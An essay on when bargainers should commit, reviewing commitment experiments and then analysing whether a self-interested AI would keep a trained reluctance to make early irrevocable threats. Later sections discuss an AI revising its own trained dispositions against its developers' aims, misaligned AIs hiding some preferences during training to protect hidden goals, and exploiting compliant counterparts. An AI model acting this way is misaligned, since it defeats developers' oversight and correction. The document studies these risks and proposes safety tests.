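The participants in these experiments could not choose when to act. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) gave 70 people that choice. Each played a firm with one rival, chosen at random each round. A firm could commit to an output in the first period, without knowing what its rival was doing, or wait until the second period and see whether the rival had committed.

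In theory, one firm should commit to producing 12 units and earn 72, while the other waits, produces 6 and earns 36. If both produce 8, each earns 64. As in Maggi's model, either firm could be the leader.

Thirty participants chose from outputs between 3 and 15 over 30 rounds, and the other 40 chose from 6, 8 and 12 over 10 rounds. The first group committed early 61 per cent of the time, and the second 34 per cent. The predicted pattern of one leader and one follower who gives way occurred in only about 5 per cent of pairings in each group. The table shows the average earnings from each first-period choice.

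| First-period choice | Wide choice of outputs | Three outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 6 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| Commit to 8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Commit to 10 | 52.2 | not available |
| Commit to 12 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Wait | 53.5 | 62.6 |

In both groups, the boldest of these commitments earned the least. A moderate early commitment earned the most in the first group, and waiting earned the most in the second, though by a small margin. Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on when to commit, and it suggests that the size of an early demand can matter more than its timing.

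Bold commitments did badly partly because both firms sometimes made them, but mostly because firms that waited refused to give way, and did so more as they gained experience. In the second half of the longer sessions, the average reply to a leader producing 12 units was nearly 10, instead of the most profitable 6. That reply would cut the leader's profit from 72 to about 25 and the follower's from 36 to about 21. Followers also produced less than was most profitable for them when a leader had shown restraint.

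In an earlier, similar experiment, Huck and colleagues assigned the roles of leader and follower. Followers there also resisted large outputs, but less strongly. People thus seem to object more to a rival who chose to take the lead than to one who was assigned it. If this also holds in bargaining, an agent that visibly hurries to commit could meet more resistance than one that happens to move first.

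In the simpler version, followers could resist and lose little. Of the 27 firms that waited and then faced a commitment to 12, only 10 gave the most profitable reply. Another 14 produced 8 units, which lowered their own profit by 4 points and the leader's by 24. The other 3 produced 12, which left both sides with nothing. In Huck and Müller's test of noisy observation, a follower who resisted a firm leader gave up two-thirds of its earnings, and few did so. The two games also differ in other ways. In particular, Huck and Müller's had no outcome with equal payoffs, so fairness gave its players less reason to resist. But the comparison suggests that an agent should not use how often counterparts resist when they have little to lose to predict how often they will resist when they have more to lose.

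Even moderate rates of refusal matter in the division of 100 units. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, about 22 per cent of people refused a demand for 65 of 100 points. If the same proportion refused an agent committed to demanding 60, the agent would expect 42.4 units, even if none of its counterparts had committed beforehand. That is only 2.4 more than it could get by waiting, and less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

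Some bargainers may also refuse because they want to seem stubborn. In theory, even a small chance that a person is unconditionally obstinate can give others a reason to act the same way. Embrey and colleagues (2015), among others, have studied this kind of reputation in the laboratory, as Chlaß and Miettinen note. An agent facing such imitation cannot tell from a refusal alone whether its counterpart will eventually concede.

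### From laboratory games to high stakes

These experiments involved small sums. Poulsen (2007), *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, also had people divide 100 points, worth about $3.60 in total, so a player who refused a demand for 65 gave up about $1.26. The students in Jena earned a median of 11 euros, and Huck, Müller and Normann's participants averaged about 20 marks or less.

Whether people would refuse unfair demands as often when large sums are at stake depends on why they refuse. If punishing an unfair demand is worth a fixed $2 to someone, they will give up $1.26 to do it, but not $350,000 of a $1 million surplus. If their resentment grows in proportion to the amount at stake, they may refuse in both cases. An experiment with only one prize size cannot distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by repeating the same commitment game with much larger prizes and comparing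 how often people refuse.

Players in these games also lose little from conflict beyond the gains from a deal, whereas a war or a strike can leave both sides worse off than before. The risk of such losses should make people more willing to concede, which favors committing first, but it also gives them a reason to avoid demands that might meet resistance. The experimental results therefore cannot simply be scaled up to serious disputes.

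Practice is another difference. The leaders in Huck and Müller's noisy games became firmer over several rounds, and the participants in Jena needed time to settle on compatible commitments. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, likewise stress that people were slow to learn to refuse to look. Poulsen suggests that people start with a general belief that information is good, as it usually is in everyday decisions. Bargainers who divide a large resource only once cannot correct that belief through practice, so first-round behaviour may better predict what they will do.

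AI systems could give way to commitments more or less often than people do. A system that cared only about its own share would accept 40 units rather than lose 20, as the theory assumes. Commitments would work better against such systems than they did against the students, and committing first would be more tempting. A system that had learned human standards of fairness might refuse as people do, and two systems with different standards might fight more than the students did.

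A direct test would let AI systems choose when to bind themselves as well as what to demand. Researchers could vary how many counterparts have already committed, how reliably each side sees the other's commitment, and the penalty for withdrawing, and compare the earnings of systems that committed early with those that waited. They would also need to include counterparts unlike any the systems had met before, since agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that strangers would agree. The stakes would still be low, because an AI system dividing points in an experiment loses nothing outside the game when bargaining fails.

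## Whether a self-interested AI would keep a reluctance to commit early

Suppose developers train an AI system to be reluctant to make irrevocable demands or threats before it knows much about its counterparts. Later, the AI becomes able to examine and change its own habits. It asks whether this reluctance serves its goals, which may not be the goals its developers intended.

An AI that intrinsically dislikes making threats has little reason to remove that dislike. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argues that preferences are likely to outlast other parts of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally work to preserve them. An AI doesn't have the same reason to preserve a mere rule about when to commit. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that an AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. If it is equally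 indifferent to restraint in bargaining, it will stay reluctant to commit early only while it benefits from doing so.

### The argument from reversibility

Keeping its reluctance to commit early leaves an AI more choices than committing to a demand for 60 of the 100 units, because it can drop the reluctance later but cannot take back the demand. Those extra choices are worth most while the AI knows little about its counterparts. The same reasoning applies to irrevocable threats.

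The claim that a self-interested AI would keep a trained reluctance to commit early is an inference from Arrow and Fisher's work on irreversible choices and Macé and colleagues' concern about premature commitments.

The option value of waiting does not by itself give a self-interested AI a reason to keep a reluctance to commit early. Dropping the reluctance is reversible, because an AI without it can still choose to wait. An AI that could reliably work out when to wait would gain nothing from the reluctance, so it is useful only to an AI whose judgement might be wrong.

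Suppose an AI believes that 90 per cent of its counterparts are responsive and that the rest are evenly divided between commitments to 60 and to 50. If responsive counterparts would claim 60 from an agent that waits, the AI expects 52 units from binding itself to 60 and only 40.5 from waiting. But suppose only 60 per cent are actually responsive, as in the original three-type example. Binding itself then brings 28 on average and waiting brings 42, so a reluctance strong enough to make the AI wait gains it 14 units. If the AI's belief were correct, the same reluctance would lose it 11.5 units. The reluctance is worth keeping if the chance of this mistake is above about 45 per cent.

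An AI that saw such a large chance of error would already have lowered its estimate and decided to wait. The reluctance helps only when the AI trusts its estimate too much, perhaps because it formed the estimate in a hurry. The AI could know that it tends to be overconfident without knowing which of its current beliefs are mistaken. It might then keep the reluctance for the same reason some people wait a day before every large purchase.

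### When the reluctance would lapse

This argument gives the AI a reason to delay committing, but not to refrain permanently. Once the AI has learned that a counterpart is uncommitted and will give way, it does better by committing than by waiting. Its reluctance would therefore lapse with the counterparts it could most easily exploit. A fast AI with good information might identify such a counterpart within minutes.

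The AI would have reason to drop the reluctance even sooner if it expected a race in which others could exploit its waiting, a penalty for looking, or mostly responsive counterparts. The earlier examples showed that each of these can make committing early better than waiting.

The AI's freedom to drop its reluctance also limits what the reluctance can achieve. A counterpart in a race to commit could not rely on restraint that the AI would abandon as soon as that became profitable. The AI could make its restraint credible by binding itself to wait, but that would also be an early, irrevocable commitment.

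### Commitments worth making early

Under this argument, the AI has much less reason to delay modest or conditional commitments. Committing to 40 never led to conflict in the three-type example, and a renegotiation clause can make conflict less destructive without committing the AI to a particular demand.

A cautious commitment can still be a mistake. DiGiovanni describes Alice, who fears conflict with Bob and commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent. She has not yet thought of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable for Bob. If she had known of that policy, she would have preferred it, and it would have strengthened her bargaining position.

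Delaying commitment too long is also dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse crude irreversible commitments, or commit in high-stakes cases without first looking for better arrangements when they have the time and tools. It warns that interventions based on such tests might "excessively delay" commitments that would support safe Pareto improvements. These improvements may then come too late to prevent a conflict, even if nothing rules them out. The Center therefore focuses on narrow, unambiguous failures of reasoning rather than broad patterns of bargaining behaviour.

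A general reluctance to commit is one of those broad patterns. An AI trained to avoid every irreversible step might refuse a surrogate goal until it was too late for one to work. A reluctance limited to unconditional demands and threats would avoid much of this problem, but the AI would have to distinguish them from commitments like surrogate goals.

### How the AI would know it had learned enough

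An AI that delays its commitments needs a way to decide when to stop waiting. One appealing policy is to make sure that AIs become wiser before they do anything irreversible in an unfamiliar domain. DiGiovanni argues that this policy leaves open the hard question of what would count as a catastrophic mistake, which agents can disagree about and no experiment can settle. The answer depends on which beliefs are reasonable before seeing the evidence, which decision theory is right, and how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of.

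He illustrates the difficulty with two copies of a highly capable AI that shares its developers' aims, which are deciding whether to cooperate with distant superintelligences. One copy puts the probability that the superintelligences make decisions the way it does at 0.213, and the other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first replies that the principles have produced good forecasts in the past, but it cannot show why that is a reason to rely on them in such a different case. The two consider consulting more copies, then an idealised version of their developers' views, but they cannot say what "idealised" means.

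A self-interested AI would face a similar problem in deciding whether to keep its reluctance to commit early. It cannot calculate what it would gain by discovering a kind of counterpart it has never imagined, so any value it puts on further thought is partly arbitrary. It might drop the reluctance too soon, or keep thinking while others settle the terms.

DiGiovanni concludes that people cannot leave all of this thinking to future AIs, because the attitudes of the first AIs they rely on will shape what later ones decide. He is mainly concerned with AIs that already share human aims. He does not argue that a self-interested AI would choose to keep a reluctance to commit early if its developers had given it one.

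### Agreements that cannot wait

The reversibility argument depends on the AI still being able to commit later, but some agreements are possible only while the parties remain uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, applies this point to agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

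In its main example, the United States and China each have some chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. At even odds, each side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. They could therefore divide the 10,000 units in many ways that both prefer to competing for everything.

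The table shows how this changes as one side becomes more likely to win. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives the least it would accept.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

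Both sides will accept an even split until the stronger side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Once the winner is certain, no split is acceptable to both.

News could also bring the odds closer together, but the surplus still shrinks on average. Suppose the stronger side's chance is 90 per cent, and news will move it to either 81 or 99 per cent with equal probability. The surplus will then be about 8,256 or 879, averaging about 4,568, compared with 6,016 now. Forethought proves that the average surplus shrinks for any starting odds, provided that both sides update rationally on the same information. The stronger side might still prefer to hold out, but the weaker side could offer it a larger share to settle now.

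Whether an AI would face this pressure depends on its values. If each side valued every additional unit as much as the last, it would expect about 5,000 units from the gamble at even odds, the same as from an even split, so sharing the risk would gain it nothing. Both sides would still have a reason to agree if a contest would be destructive, but that reason would remain after the odds became clear.

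The agreements also differ from the demands that the AI is reluctant to make. Both sides consent to the terms, so they cannot lock in incompatible ones. The deal is possible because the sides are uncertain who would win, whereas an AI delays a demand to learn how its counterpart will behave. It could sometimes learn this before either side learns who would win. But an AI that was reluctant to make any irrevocable commitment would also miss these agreements, and it might lose far more than it gained by waiting.

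Forethought takes seriously the risk that people would make such agreements before they were wise enough, and suggests ways to limit the damage. The parties could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, for example at 10 per cent. They could let a later AI model cancel a deal that was poorly conceived when they made it. They could also set an expiry date or plan to renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. However, a fixed term can encourage the parties to race for a stronger position before it ends, and by then one side may be much more powerful.

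These safeguards make early agreements less final, which suits an AI that wants to keep its options open, but they do not help it find a counterpart it can trust. The calculation assumes that the two sides agree on the odds and can enforce the bargain, and an AI that knows little about its counterpart may not be sure of either.

### What developers might want instead

A self-interested AI would stay reluctant to commit early only for its own benefit, while its developers might want it to show restraint even when threats would benefit it. The AI's counterpart might be a group of people, or another AI that shares human values. The interests of the AI and its developers diverge most when the counterpart is compliant, because the AI then has the least reason of its own for restraint.

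In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considered which traits people should prefer in AIs that turn out misaligned. His candidates included an absence of spite, diminishing returns to resources, and a decision theory that favours cooperation. A reluctance to commit early was not on the list, so adding it would extend his proposal. Stastny recommends Finnveden's work in *Plan B* (2025) but says he is very uncertain which traits would be good to instil.

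Developers might be able to influence such traits even in an AI whose goals they had failed to control, and Stastny offers some tentative reasons. Many different hidden goals would lead an AI to behave well in training in order to protect them, so training may leave room to influence which one it has. Misrepresenting all its preferences may also have drawbacks for the AI, so it might hide only some of them. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, likewise think that some values might carry over to misaligned systems. They expect competition between companies to limit what developers can choose, but less so for behaviour in rare situations, which market pressure does not directly shape. Irrevocable threats between powerful AIs might be one such situation.

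Restraint could also harm the people it is meant to protect, because an AI known never to make threats may have to accept worse terms from counterparts that do.

A preference that made early threats unattractive might last longer than a rule against them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have, so that a misaligned AI would prefer modest payment to a risky rebellion. An AI trained this way would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The paper suggests that such preferences would be stable under reflection. An AI that asked whether its caution served its goals would judge by goals that already included the caution.

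Such an AI might delay its demands without any separate reluctance to commit early, but only if it was cautious enough. The AI that wrongly believes 90 per cent of its counterparts are responsive is again an example, assuming its preferences have the mathematical form that the paper recommends. It would wait if it were willing to accept 20 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, but if it needed 40 units to give up that chance, it would still bind itself to demanding 60.

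For either kind of training, the main uncertainty is whether behaviour learned in safe, low-stakes tests would survive in a real contest for power. Finnveden doubts that the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, would reliably carry over to situations where people had lost control. Forethought reports that in initial experiments with language models, risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, from low stakes to astronomically high ones, but those experiments did not test a reluctance to commit.

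Finnveden also proposed testing whether models with surrogate goals would try to keep them when modifying themselves or designing future systems. Researchers could adapt that test by letting a model with the trained reluctance write its successor's bargaining instructions. They could vary how much the model knew about the successor's counterparts and how readily those counterparts would yield. If the model kept the reluctance only when it knew little about them, that would fit the reversibility argument. If it also kept the reluctance against counterparts certain to yield, the training might have given it something closer to a preference.
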